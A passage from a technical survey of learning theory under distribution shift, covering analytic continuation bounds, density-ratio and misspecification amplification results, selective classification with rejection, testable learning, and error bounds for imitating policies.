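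A better proof could not remove this limitation without further assumptions. Let f(x) = x, and let g(x) = x up to 1 and 2 − x beyond it. Both functions are Lipschitz with constant 1 and agree on all training inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, but at distance r beyond 1 they differ by 2r. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not account for how the model was selected during training. They use the bound to choose training distributions closer to the expected test distributions.

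### Analytic continuation

A much stronger kind of smoothness does rule out sudden turns. A function is holomorphic, or analytic, if it equals a convergent power series near every point, including points with complex coordinates. If two holomorphic functions agree exactly on an interval, they also agree wherever both can be extended as holomorphic functions, a process called analytic continuation.

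When a holomorphic function is known only approximately on a region, bounding the error outside that region requires a further assumption. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that two holomorphic functions can differ by any amount at a point outside the region, however small their maximum difference ε within it. Limiting the functions' size bounds the difference outside. If they differ by at most 1 throughout a larger region, their difference at a point z of that region is at most ε^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on z.

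For functions known on the interval from −1 to 1, Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, give the exponent explicitly. Suppose f is holomorphic and bounded inside an ellipse in the complex plane that has its foci at −1 and 1 and half-axes that add up to ρ. For x > 1, let ζ(x) = x + √(x² − 1). Then

α(x) = 1 − ln ζ(x)/ln ρ.

If ρ = 4, the ellipse crosses the real line at 2.125. At x = 1.25, ζ is 2 and α is 1/2, so data accurate to 10⁻⁶ determine f to about 10⁻³, ignoring constants. At the edge of the ellipse, α is 0 and the data determine nothing. Demanet and Townsend achieve this accuracy with a least-squares polynomial of carefully limited degree, and prove that no method can do substantially better. Once there are enough samples, more don't help against worst-case errors of size ε, though independent random errors partly average out.

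How quickly correct digits are lost depends strongly on the shape of the region. In a disk, the number of correct digits falls in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the centre. In a long strip with a half-width of 1, it falls exponentially with distance along the strip. Trefethen calculates that getting three correct digits at a distance of 2π along the strip requires starting with 45,000 digits.

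### Sup-norm bounds beyond the training region

*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) extends these ideas to functions of many inputs, or even infinitely many. The training inputs are uniform on a box whose sides all run from −1 to 1. The test inputs may follow any distribution on a larger box, whose i-th side runs from −ωᵢ to ωᵢ, even one that puts all its probability outside the training box.

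The target must be holomorphic in a family of regions around the training box. Each input i has a number bᵢ that is large if the target is less smooth in that input. An ellipse with parameter ρᵢ for each input belongs to the family if

Σ bᵢ × ((ρᵢ + 1/ρᵢ)/2 − 1) ≤ τ,

where τ is a fixed budget, and the target must be bounded by 1 on all these regions. A large ellipse for one input uses up budget that the others could have had. The larger box must then satisfy, for some p between 0 and 1,

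Σ bᵢ × (rᵢ − 1) < τ, where rᵢ = ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p − 1).

The products bᵢrᵢ must also shrink fast enough that the sum of their p-th powers is finite even when each product is replaced by the largest one from its position onwards. This always holds when the number of inputs is finite.

Under these conditions, Adcock and colleagues prove that a least-squares fit to m samples has, with high probability, an error everywhere in the larger box of at most

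C × (m/log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p) + ‖noise‖₂/log² m,

up to a constant factor. Here C depends on the smoothness, the box and p, and ‖noise‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared label errors. A smaller p gives a faster rate but a smaller box. The following table takes all sides equal and sets τ to seven times the sum of the bᵢ. It ignores constants and logarithms.

| p | Error with exact labels | Each side may extend to just under | Best accuracy if labels are off by up to 10⁻⁶ |
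|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/m | 1.25 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2/3 | 1/√m | 1.59 | 10⁻³ |
| 4/5 | 1/m^(1/4) | 2.125 | 10⁻² |

The proof replaces the added Wasserstein term with a multiplying factor. For a class of models, let Δ be the largest ratio, over all pairs of models, of their maximum difference on the larger box to their L2 difference on the training box. If the class contains a good approximation to the target on both boxes, the fitted model's maximum error on the larger box is at most a small term plus Δ times its L2 error in training. The maximum error can then fall as the L2 error tends to zero, which never happens with a fixed added term. For a well-chosen set of k polynomial terms, Δ is at most √k, but for all polynomials of degree up to 10 in one input, the corresponding bound at ω = 1.25 is about 10,000.

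Adcock and colleagues describe a "blessing of high dimensionality". With one input, the error of a polynomial fit falls exponentially fast inside the training interval, but only as a power of m when the fit is stably extrapolated outside it. With very many inputs, the error falls only as a power of m even inside the box, and it falls at the same power outside if the sides grow by a constant factor within the limit above. If the target is smooth enough in the later inputs, their sides can grow without limit, but the error then falls more slowly.

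The theorem has substantial practical limits. For a million samples, m/log⁴ m is only about 27. Ordinary label noise is also a problem because the theorem allows for the worst case. With label errors of typical size 0.1, the noise term grows from about 0.5 at a million samples to about 3 at a hundred million. The estimator requires the size of the larger box in advance, and computing the estimator would generally mean solving an impractical number of least-squares problems. A version for tanh networks allows only a discrete set of values for the hidden weights.

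More practical methods did better in the experiments than the theory predicts. For a product of 32 simple fractions, the theorem guarantees convergence only for sides below 1.343, but an adaptive polynomial fit converged at 1.6 and 1.8. Adcock and colleagues also trained ordinary tanh networks with 15 layers on standard engineering formulas. For an electrical circuit with six inputs, the error with m samples fell roughly as m^(−0.40) on the training box and m^(−0.19) on a box 30 per cent larger. Halving the error therefore took about six times as many samples on the training box and 38 times as many on the larger one.

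Other experiments used neural operators. One learned to predict a fluid's motion from its initial state, and its error kept falling on initial states rougher than any in training. In this test and one on the weight of an aircraft wing, the squared errors were far smaller than the Wasserstein distances, so a bound based on those distances would have been much too pessimistic. But both tests measured average error under the shifted distribution, so they don't check the theorem's claim about every point.

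### Policies over text and actions

For a policy over text, even the conversion at the start of this section gives only a weak guarantee at each prompt. Changing one token, such as "now" to "not", can reverse the correct response, so the error may go from 0 to 1 between neighbouring prompts. A model turns tokens into vectors, so slopes between them can be defined, but K must be large if two such prompts have nearby vectors. The data are also isolated points, with no positive density over any region of the vector space.

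Holomorphy doesn't solve the problem either. In the example of Abbe and colleagues, both x₀x₁ and x₀ + x₁ − 1 are polynomials and therefore holomorphic everywhere. Their difference is (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁), which is zero at the three corners of the square that appear in training and 4 at the missing corner. Samples from the interior of the square would distinguish the two functions, but a string of bits is always a corner. The theorem of Adcock and colleagues requires training inputs that fill a box, and no collection of prompts does that. Longer prompts add coordinates about which the training data may contain no information.

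Policies that read continuous sensors and control continuous movements are better candidates, but sharp decision thresholds still cause problems. Suppose a vehicle brakes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−100x)), where x is a sensor reading between −1 and 1. The probability rises from 1 to 99 per cent over about a twentieth of the sensor's range. It is smooth for real x but becomes infinite at the imaginary points ±iπ/100. The largest ellipse that avoids these points crosses the real line at about 1.0005, so the theory of Demanet and Townsend supports extrapolation only 0.05 per cent beyond the data.

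Samples can miss a narrow bump in the target, so knowledge of the task has to justify assuming that the target satisfies the smoothness condition. Mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many differential equations depend holomorphically on the parameters, so the condition might hold when a network replaces a physics solver inside a controller. The controller's choice of action would need a separate argument, particularly if a small change in the predicted state can change the action.

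## Changed input distributions and the density ratio

The Wasserstein bound of the previous section limits the effect of a shift by how far the inputs move. Another approach compares how often each input occurs before and after the shift, and it needs no smoothness. Let p and q be the densities of P and Q, let e(x) = |f(x) − g(x)|, and suppose that q(x) ≤ C × p(x) for every x. Then

E_Q e² = E_P [(q/p) × e²] ≤ C × E_P e².

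The equality rewrites an average under Q as a weighted average under P. The inequality replaces every weight with the largest one, which is valid because e² is never negative. The target f has to be the same under both distributions, an assumption statisticians call covariate shift.

If patients over 80 make up 1 per cent of the training data and half the patients at a new hospital, the density ratio for that group is 50, so the mean squared error can rise at most 50-fold. When Q gives the region A a probability of one tenth, the density ratio there is 100,000, and the mean squared error of the one-in-a-million network rises by that full factor because the network makes no errors outside A.

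Among all shifts with density ratio at most C, the most damaging one puts all its probability on the fraction 1/C of training inputs with the largest errors. For C = 100, the worst-case error is therefore the average squared error over the worst 1 per cent of training inputs. As C grows, this average approaches the largest squared error over the support.

C can be large even when no single coordinate changes much. If 100 independent coordinates each have a density ratio of up to 1.1, the joint ratio can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

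### Averaging the ratio instead of taking its maximum

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a version that depends on the typical size of the ratio. The chi-squared divergence χ²(Q‖P) is the mean of (q/p − 1)² under P, so the mean of (q/p)² is 1 + χ²(Q‖P). It follows that

E_Q e = E_P [(q/p) × e] ≤ √(1 + χ²(Q‖P)) × √(E_P e²).

This bounds the mean absolute error under Q by the L2 error under P. If no error exceeds 1, the right-hand side also bounds the mean squared error under Q, because e² is at most e. In the one-in-a-million example, 1 + χ² is about 10,000, so the bound is about 100 × 10⁻³ = 0.1, which matches the actual error under Q.

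The chi-squared version can be finite when C is infinite. Any shift in the mean of a normal distribution makes the density ratio unbounded in one tail, so C is infinite. But if the means of 100 independent normal coordinates each shift by 0.1 standard deviations, the factor √(1 + χ²) is only 1.65. If each shifts by half a standard deviation, the factor is about 270,000.

Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, show that the effect of an unbounded ratio depends on how often it is large. In their simplest example, the training density is e^(−x) for positive x and the test density is x × e^(−x), so the ratio is x. Suppose the mean squared error in training is 10⁻⁶ and no error exceeds 1. Inputs below 17 have a ratio of at most 17, so they contribute at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ to the test error. Inputs above 17 have a test probability of less than 10⁻⁶, so the total is at most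 about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. A ratio that never exceeded 18 would give the same bound. In their simulations, an estimator fitted to the training data without correction could beat one that weighted each example by the true density ratio.

If Q puts probability η > 0 outside the support of P, both C and χ² are infinite, and bounds based on them are too pessimistic when η is small. If C instead bounds the density ratio only inside the support, and no error exceeds 1, then the mean squared error under Q is at most C × E_P e² + η. The second term is harmless for many purposes when η = 0.001, although more training data from P will not reduce it. At η = 1, the bound allows an error of 1 on every input.

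If an attacker always sends the same prompt, the density ratio is 1 divided by that prompt's probability. For a 100-token prompt under the uniform distribution from the earlier example, the ratio is 10⁴⁷⁰.

### Misspecification amplification

More data can offset any finite C for the part of a network's training error that comes from a shortage of data, but not for the part that comes from misspecification, which remains even with unlimited data. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, studied this misspecification error when the model class contains a function within ε of the target at every input, as a sup-norm approximation theorem would provide. That function's mean squared error is at most ε² under any test distribution.

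Least squares may pick a different function. For a finite class of m functions with values between −1 and 1, fitted to n samples, Amortila and colleagues bound its mean squared error under Q, with probability 1 − δ, by

C × (3ε² + 56 ln(m/δ)/(3n)).

Only the second term vanishes as n grows. They prove that least squares can actually incur the factor C in the first term. Whenever √C × ε is at most 1/2, there are distributions and a class of two functions for which least squares with unlimited data has a test error arbitrarily close to Cε². They call this misspecification amplification.

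Take C = 10,000 and ε = 0.005. The training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and each label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the target is 0.5 everywhere. The test inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.0001, which makes the density ratio 10,000. One function in the class is wrong by 0.005 everywhere. The other is exactly right except between 0 and 0.0001, where it is wrong by almost 0.5.

| Function | Prediction up to 0.0001 | Prediction elsewhere | Mean squared error in training | Mean squared error in testing |
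|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |
| Bad | just under 1 | 0.5 | just under 0.000025 | just under 0.25 |
| Average of the two | 0.75 | 0.5025 | 0.000013 | 0.064 |

The bad function is slightly more accurate than the good one on 99.99 per cent of the inputs and much less accurate on the rest, where the test inputs fall. Its training error is slightly lower, so least squares chooses it, and its test error is 10,000 times that of the good function. Methods that can also return mixtures of the two do only somewhat better. The mixture with the lowest training error is the plain average in the last row, and its test error is still about 2,500 times that of the good function.

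Minimising the largest deviation from the labels can also fail to give a sup-norm guarantee. Amortila and colleagues give the example of a single input whose label is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The correct prediction, 1/4, is off by 3/4 when the label is 1, while a prediction of 1/2 is always off by 1/2. Minimising the largest deviation therefore selects 1/2 over 1/4, however much data there is.

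### Disagreement-based regression

Their remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares two functions only at inputs where they differ substantially. It picks the f that minimises, over the class, the largest value over all g in the class of

average of 1{|f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ} × [(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²],

where the average is over the training sample and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ is 3ε, or 0.015 in the example. The good and bad functions differ by only 0.005 over most of the interval, so the method ignores that part. Only the inputs up to 0.0001 count, and there the bad function loses heavily.

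To see why the factor C disappears, let g be a function within ε of the target everywhere. At any input where f and g differ by at least 3ε, f is at least 2ε from the target, so g is closer. Every input in the comparison therefore counts against f on average, and f can't make up for a large error in one place with small gains elsewhere. With probability 1 − δ, the chosen function satisfies

E_P [1{e ≥ 4ε} × (e² − ε²)] ≤ 160 ln(2m/δ)/(3n).

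The quantity in brackets is never negative, so changing the distribution to Q multiplies the right-hand side by at most C. Errors below 4ε contribute at most 16ε² under any distribution, and the subtracted ε² adds another ε². The test error is therefore at most 17ε² plus a term of order C × ln(m/δ)/n. In the example, 17ε² is 0.000425.

The method still needs enough data from the region that Q favours. With the constants in the proof and δ = 0.05, the second term falls to 0.000425 only after about 5.5 billion samples, even with just two functions in the class. Another version of the bound replaces 17ε² with 10ε², but its second term shrinks only as 1/√n. Nobody knows the best possible constant. The objective is neither smooth nor convex, and Amortila and colleagues say that it does not appear to be computationally tractable. When ε is unknown, τ can be chosen from the data.

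The result is also not a sup-norm guarantee. For fixed ε, the probability under P of an error of 4ε or more shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but it need not reach zero, and the errors in that region can be large. The bound is useful only because Q assigns that region at most C times its probability under P.

A universal approximation theorem in the sup norm thus doesn't guarantee that ordinary training on squared loss will yield a network that is accurate in the sup norm. Training ranks functions by their average error under P, so a function with concentrated errors can rank above one that is accurate everywhere. If the theorem holds only in L2(P), the class might contain only the function with concentrated errors, and then no method that must return a member of the class can avoid that function's test error.

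A larger network can reduce ε, but it may have to be much larger. For C = 10,000, keeping Cε² at 0.0001 requires ε = 0.0001, whereas the good function would need only ε = 0.01. For Barron's class, the sup error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons, so reducing ε by a factor of 100 takes about 10,000 times as many neurons. The larger class also needs more samples. Amplification is a worst case, and how often it happens to networks in practice is an open question.

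Deng and colleagues point out that their count of substantially different networks holds under every input distribution because it uses the sup norm. A count based on errors at the training points can treat two networks as the same when they agree there but differ elsewhere. In learning theory, their count gives an upper bound on how much data a learner would need from Q, but it does not bound the error under Q of a network trained only on P.

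### Value functions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, changing the policy shifts the input distribution, because the new policy visits different states from the one that collected the data. Training a policy against a learned reward model shifts that model's inputs in the same way. Many methods learn a value function V, which gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values lie between 0 and 100.

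Value iteration repeatedly replaces V by TV, where

(TV)(s) = the maximum over actions of the expected value of (reward + γV(next state)).

With a network, each new estimate only approximates TV. Suppose the sup error of every such step is at most ε. Applying T to two functions shrinks their largest difference by a factor of at least γ, so the distance to the optimal value function after each step is at most ε plus γ times the distance before it. The distance settles at no more than ε/(1 − γ). The policy then chooses the action that looks best according to V. If V is off by at most η, each choice costs at most 2γη, and over all future steps the discounted cost adds up to at most 2γη/(1 − γ). Together these give the classical bound,

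loss from any starting state ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99, the factor is 19,800. A sup error of 0.001 per step could cause a loss of almost 20 out of a possible 100, and guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires a sup error of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Regression does not usually provide a sup error. Rémi Munos, whose papers of 2003 and 2007 Amortila and colleagues cite, proved bounds that start from an L^p error instead. Let μ be the distribution of the training states, and suppose that no transition, from any state under any action, makes a next state more than C times as likely as it is under μ. The number C is a concentrability coefficient, which is a density ratio that holds for all policies at once. If every step has an L^p(μ) error of at most ε, the loss from any starting state is in the long run at most

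2γ/(1 − γ)² × C^(1/p) × ε.

For p = 2 and C = 100 the factor is 198,000, so guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires an L2 error below about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The bound holds for every starting state, even though it assumes only a small average error. This is possible because random transitions spread probability over many states, so a policy can't reliably steer into a small region where V is wrong. If transitions are deterministic and states are continuous, each transition leads to a single point and C is infinite. Munos also gave a version that compares only the long-run distribution of future states with μ. It can cover such cases, but it bounds only the average loss over starting states.

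The factor √C for p = 2 is another case of misspecification amplification, since √(Cε²) = √C × ε. Amortila and colleagues removed it for learning from a fixed data set. Their class must contain a function of state and action that satisfies the Bellman equation (the fixed-point condition behind value iteration) to within ε everywhere. It must also approximate the Bellman update of each of its members to within ε. Under concentrability, a standard method then has a loss of order ε√C/(1 − γ), while the same method with disagreement-based regression has a loss of order ε/(1 − γ), plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and C = 10,000, the ε terms are 10 and 0.1 respectively, ignoring constants. Both have only one factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the method looks for a single function that nearly satisfies the equation, so errors don't accumulate over iterations.

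This improvement depends on how one measures coverage. A weaker condition compares the size of the Bellman errors of functions in the class under the two distributions, rather than the densities. Earlier lower bounds show that, under this weaker condition, no method that uses a reasonable number of samples can avoid amplification.

### Declining to answer

All the bounds so far need some limit on the density ratio. A learner can drop that limit if it may decline to answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give guarantees for classification under any P and Q, even with no overlap. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. In their definition, called PQ learning, two quantities must be small:

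- the probability under Q that an input is in S and h gets it wrong;
- the probability under P that an input is outside S.

No absolute limit on rejections under Q is possible, because the learner may have to reject everything if Q is entirely new. However, the rejection rate under Q is at most the rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. A change-of-measure bound also implies that if the learner rejects 1 per cent of inputs from P, at most 10 per cent of inputs from Q are both rejected and at most ten times as likely under Q as under P.

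The unlabelled test inputs are essential because some inputs are suspicious only as a group. Suppose a spammer finds one explicit image that a filter misses and sends it a million times. Each copy looks ordinary on its own, so a filter that decided in advance what to reject would pass them all.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first fits h to the training data. It then looks for another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects all inputs where c and h disagree and searches again among the rest. Every round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The true classifier f is a candidate for c because it agrees with h on the training data, so the algorithm can't stop while h is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted test inputs. It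 never rejects a training example and, by a standard argument, it also accepts most fresh draws from P.

With high probability, the error under Q is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate under P is at most ε*, where ε* is about √(8d ln(2n)/n). Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces, which classify inputs by the side of a plane they fall on, d is 11 when each input has ten features. A million examples then give an error of at most 7.2 per cent and a rejection rate of at most 3.6 per cent. Ignoring logarithms, halving these bounds takes four times as many examples, compared with twice as many when there is no shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes require this slower rate.

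A similar bound holds when an attacker who knows P, f, h, the training data and the algorithm picks the test inputs one by one. In the halfspace example, errors make up at most about 2.1 per cent of the test set, which is a strong result against such an attacker but still allows about 21,000 errors in a million inputs. The learner has to see the test inputs before choosing S, so a system that must respond at once can only use the method afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running it daily on an image filter's traffic and sending the rejected images for inspection.

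The main theorem assumes that f is in the class and stays the same between training and test. If the best classifier is wrong on a fraction η of both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the error and rejection rates are both below the order of √η. With η at one in 10,000, at least one of those rates can be about 1 per cent. Rejections may also fall mostly on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning to compensate for unrepresentative training data, such as when a face classifier is trained mainly on images of light-skinned people.

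### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron calls a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any data set, and for many simple classes that problem is computationally intractable. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) looks for efficient algorithms in a setting where the learner accepts or rejects the whole test set. If the learner accepts, its classifier must, with high probability, have test error at most ε. If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner must usually accept.

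The second requirement is weak, since the learner may reject any test set whose distribution differs from P, even if the shift is harmless. The guarantee is that any test set it accepts is safe.

Their general algorithm estimates the averages under Q of all products of up to k coordinates and rejects if any differs noticeably from its value under P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and classifies by the polynomial's sign. The method works if one polynomial lies below the target and another above it at every input, and the average squared gap between them is small under P. The two polynomials still bound the target under Q because they do so at every input, and the test ensures that the average squared gap stays small under Q because the squared gap is itself a polynomial.

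Learners of this kind still can't learn some classes efficiently. For convex sets under normally distributed inputs in d dimensions, ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly √d, while any learner of this kind needs time exponential in d.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to networks with real-valued outputs, using sup-norm approximation. A polynomial that is close to the target network at every point of a ball stays close under any test distribution on that ball. The learner fits its own polynomial by least squares, and a test on unlabelled data checks that squared differences between such polynomials are not much larger under Q than under P. Because of this test, a sup-norm existence theorem and L2 training together give a guarantee under Q. For sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and bounded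 inputs, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs and in 1/ε if the weights are bounded and P meets a further tail condition. Even for a single ReLU neuron, the running time includes a factor exponential in 1/ε.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions on P, rejecting whole test sets is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs. A learner that rejects a test set of m inputs has told P and Q apart, so it can be turned into a rule that guesses which distribution a single input came from, with accuracy about 1/m better than chance. Combining many such rules divides the input space into regions. The new learner, which can reject single inputs, rejects those in regions that contain mostly test inputs and answers in regions where the original learner accepts.

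An efficient learner of either kind for halfspaces under arbitrary P would therefore imply an efficient way to learn DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs), a problem that has been open for decades. But halfspaces can be learned efficiently if, before seeing the test set, the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

When P is a known, simple distribution, individual inputs can now be rejected much faster. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that handles DNF formulas with s terms on uniformly random bits in time d^(O(log² s)), where the best earlier method took about d^(√s). The algorithm enforces a condition that resembles a density-ratio bound. Among the inputs that the classifier labels 1, and separately among those it labels 0, the average of any non-negative low-degree polynomial over the accepted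 test inputs must be at most R times its average in training. A true density-ratio bound would require this for every non-negative function. Whenever some polynomial violates the condition, the algorithm rejects the inputs where that polynomial is large.

If the learner may reject a fraction η of training inputs, its error on accepted test inputs is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε.

Here opt is the lowest training error in the class, and λ_train and λ_test are the training and test errors of the function that does best on the two distributions combined. Suppose opt and λ_train are both 0.1 per cent. Rejecting 10 per cent of training inputs limits the last two terms to 2 per cent plus ε, but rejecting only 1 per cent limits them to 20 per cent plus ε.

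The sum λ = λ_train + λ_test appears in all these guarantees when the class does not fit the labels perfectly. It measures how well one function can fit both distributions. No amount of unlabelled data is enough to estimate it, because the correct labels could change in a region that training never covered without changing the inputs.

Standard guarantees add opt to λ, so even with no shift they allow an error of 3 × opt, or 15 per cent when the best classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the extra term. The classifier h must satisfy, for every f in the class,

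Pr_Q[h ≠ f] ≤ Pr_P[y ≠ f] + ε.

A learner can check this without test labels. Under Q, h can be wrong only where it differs from f or where f is wrong, so adding Pr_Q[y ≠ f] to both sides gives a test error of at most λ + ε, which is 10 per cent plus ε in the example.

Stavropoulos also proves the first lower bound of order d^(1/ε), up to constants in the exponent, for halfspaces with normally distributed training inputs. It applies to algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, including gradient descent and moment matching. The best known algorithm takes about d^(1/ε²) steps. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these are 10²⁰ and 10²⁰⁰ steps, although the unknown constants in the exponents could change both figures greatly.

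## Distances between whole sequences and the errors of imitating policies

The guarantees so far mostly concern one output for each input. A policy that writes text or controls a robot produces a sequence of outputs, and each output affects the next input, so the policy's mistakes can shift its input distribution. Sequence-level distances account for this by comparing the probabilities of whole sequences.

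Let x be a prompt drawn from P, and let y = (y₁, …, y_H) be a response of H tokens or actions. The demonstrator, the policy that supplies the training examples, assigns y probability p(y|x). The imitator, trained on those examples, assigns it probability q(y|x). As in the first section, the KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q) under the demonstrator, and the squared Hellinger distance h² is 1 − Σ √(pq), here averaged over prompts. A small KL divergence makes the Hellinger and total variation distances small, because 2h² ≤ KL and total variation is at most √(KL/2). But the KL divergence can be infinite even when the other two are tiny.

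### The chain rule

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ln [p(y|x)/q(y|x)] = Σ ln [p(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) / q(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1})], summed over t from 1 to H.

By the chain rule, the KL divergence between whole responses equals the sum, over all positions, of the average KL divergence between the demonstrator's and imitator's next-token distributions. An average divergence of 10⁻⁵ per token adds up to 0.01 over 1,000 tokens. The averages are over histories from the demonstrator, so ordinary next-token training, which minimises the imitator's average log loss on demonstrations, also minimises the sequence-level KL divergence.

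For an agent, the probability of a trajectory also includes the probability of each response from the environment. These response probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio, so *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) can define the divergence between trajectories as a sum of divergences between action choices. They cancel only if the environment stays the same. If an agent's tools or users behave differently after deployment, the agent will encounter histories that have little or no weight in the sum.

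### What a small divergence rules out

Suppose the demonstrator never deletes a user's files at any point in a response, and the imitator does so with probability a. Sorting responses into those with and without a deletion cannot increase the KL divergence. After sorting, the demonstrator gives the harmless group probability 1 and the imitator gives it 1 − a, so

KL ≥ ln(1/(1 − a)), and hence a ≤ 1 − e^(−KL) ≤ KL.

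The inequality holds for each prompt and also on average over prompts. A divergence of 0.01 therefore means at most 1 per cent of responses contain a deletion, however long the responses are. The same limit applies to anything else the demonstrator never does, and nobody has to list those things in advance. A similar argument with the Hellinger distance gives a ≤ 2h².

The bound is weaker for acts that the demonstrator performs occasionally. If the demonstrator deletes files in one response in a million and the divergence is 0.001, the imitator may delete them in about one response in a thousand, or 1,000 times as often.

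A bound on KL(p‖q) also requires the imitator to give some probability to everything the demonstrator might do. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves such a bound for problems with S states and A actions. In its simplest form, the imitator takes an action with probability

(times the demonstrator took it in this state + 1) / (visits to this state + A).

In a state with four actions and 1,000 visits, an action that the demonstrator never took gets probability 1/1,004. In a state that no demonstration visited, every action gets probability 1/4, including the disastrous ones. The KL divergence from N demonstrations is at most of order SAH/N, up to logarithms, and no method can do much better. For S = 100 states, A = 4 actions and H = 20 steps, the full bound is about 32 after a million demonstrations, which rules out almost nothing, and about 0.007 after ten billion.

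### Compounding errors

Suppose the demonstrator always takes one particular action at each step, and the imitator takes the same action with probability 0.999, independently each time. Over 1,000 steps, the imitator takes a different action at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The chain rule for KL divergence gives the same answer. Each step adds −ln 0.999, or about 0.001, so the total divergence is about 1, and 1 − e⁻¹ is 63 per cent.

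A slip can also lead to further slips. A driver who never leaves the road provides no examples of how to get back onto it, so an imitator that drifts onto the verge has nothing to copy. Let ε be the imitator's average error rate per step on the demonstrator's own histories. The chance of any slip in H steps is at most Hε. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, a slip reduces the total reward by at most H, so the expected loss is at most εH². Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) report in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it cannot be improved in general, even for problems with three states. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 out of a possible reward of 100 over 100 steps, and the full 1,000 over 1,000 steps.

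One remedy is to let the imitator act, then ask the demonstrator which actions were right in the states the imitator reached. DAgger, the best-known method of this kind, replaces H² in the bound with μH, where μ is the most that one wrong action can increase the total loss if the demonstrator then takes over. μ is small when the demonstrator can easily recover from the mistake. However, the demonstrator has to be available during training.

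### Log loss and the missing horizon factor

Foster and colleagues showed that the extra factor of H can disappear even without such access. They study behaviour cloning, which means imitation by ordinary supervised learning, with the log loss. The learner picks the policy that gives the n demonstrations the highest probability. If the class contains |Π| policies, including the demonstrator, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen policy satisfies

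h² ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

This classical fact has a short proof. If a policy r in the class has squared Hellinger distance h² from the demonstrator p, then the expected value of √(r/p) on a random demonstration is 1 − h². Over n independent demonstrations, the expected product of these ratios is (1 − h²)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nh²). By Markov's inequality, e^(−nh²) also bounds the probability that r's likelihood matches or exceeds the demonstrator's. A union bound over the class then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy with h² above ln(|Π|/δ)/n matches or exceeds the demonstrator's likelihood. The length H does not appear in the bound because each demonstration counts as one sample, however many steps it has.

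Combined with a ≤ 2h², this means the chance that the imitator ever does something the demonstrator never does is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, this bound falls to 1 per cent with about 4.4 billion demonstrations, for responses of any fixed length. The result also holds for demonstrators that choose at random among acceptable responses, as people do when they write.

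If the demonstrator is deterministic, any departure from its actions is something it never does. The imitator earns the same reward until it departs, so its expected loss is at most the chance of a departure times R, the largest possible total reward. Foster and colleagues state the resulting bound as

loss ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

This is consistent with the 63 per cent calculation. An imitator with an independent error of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps has a squared Hellinger distance of about 0.39, which is still harmful. The theorem implies that enough demonstrations will exclude such an imitator, because its small errors add up to a detectably lower likelihood.

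How the required number of demonstrations grows with H depends on the demonstrator and the policy class. The table is for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and omits constants and logarithms of H and n. Π_t is the set of choices for a single step.

| Demonstrator | Policy class | Bound on the loss | Demonstrations needed to lose at most 1 when H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Same parameters at every step | H ln\|Π\|/n | 1,000 × ln\|Π\| |
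| Deterministic | Separate parameters for each step | H² ln\|Π_t\|/n | 1 million × ln\|Π_t\| |
| Random | Same parameters at every step | H √(ln\|Π\|/n) | 1 million × ln\|Π\| |

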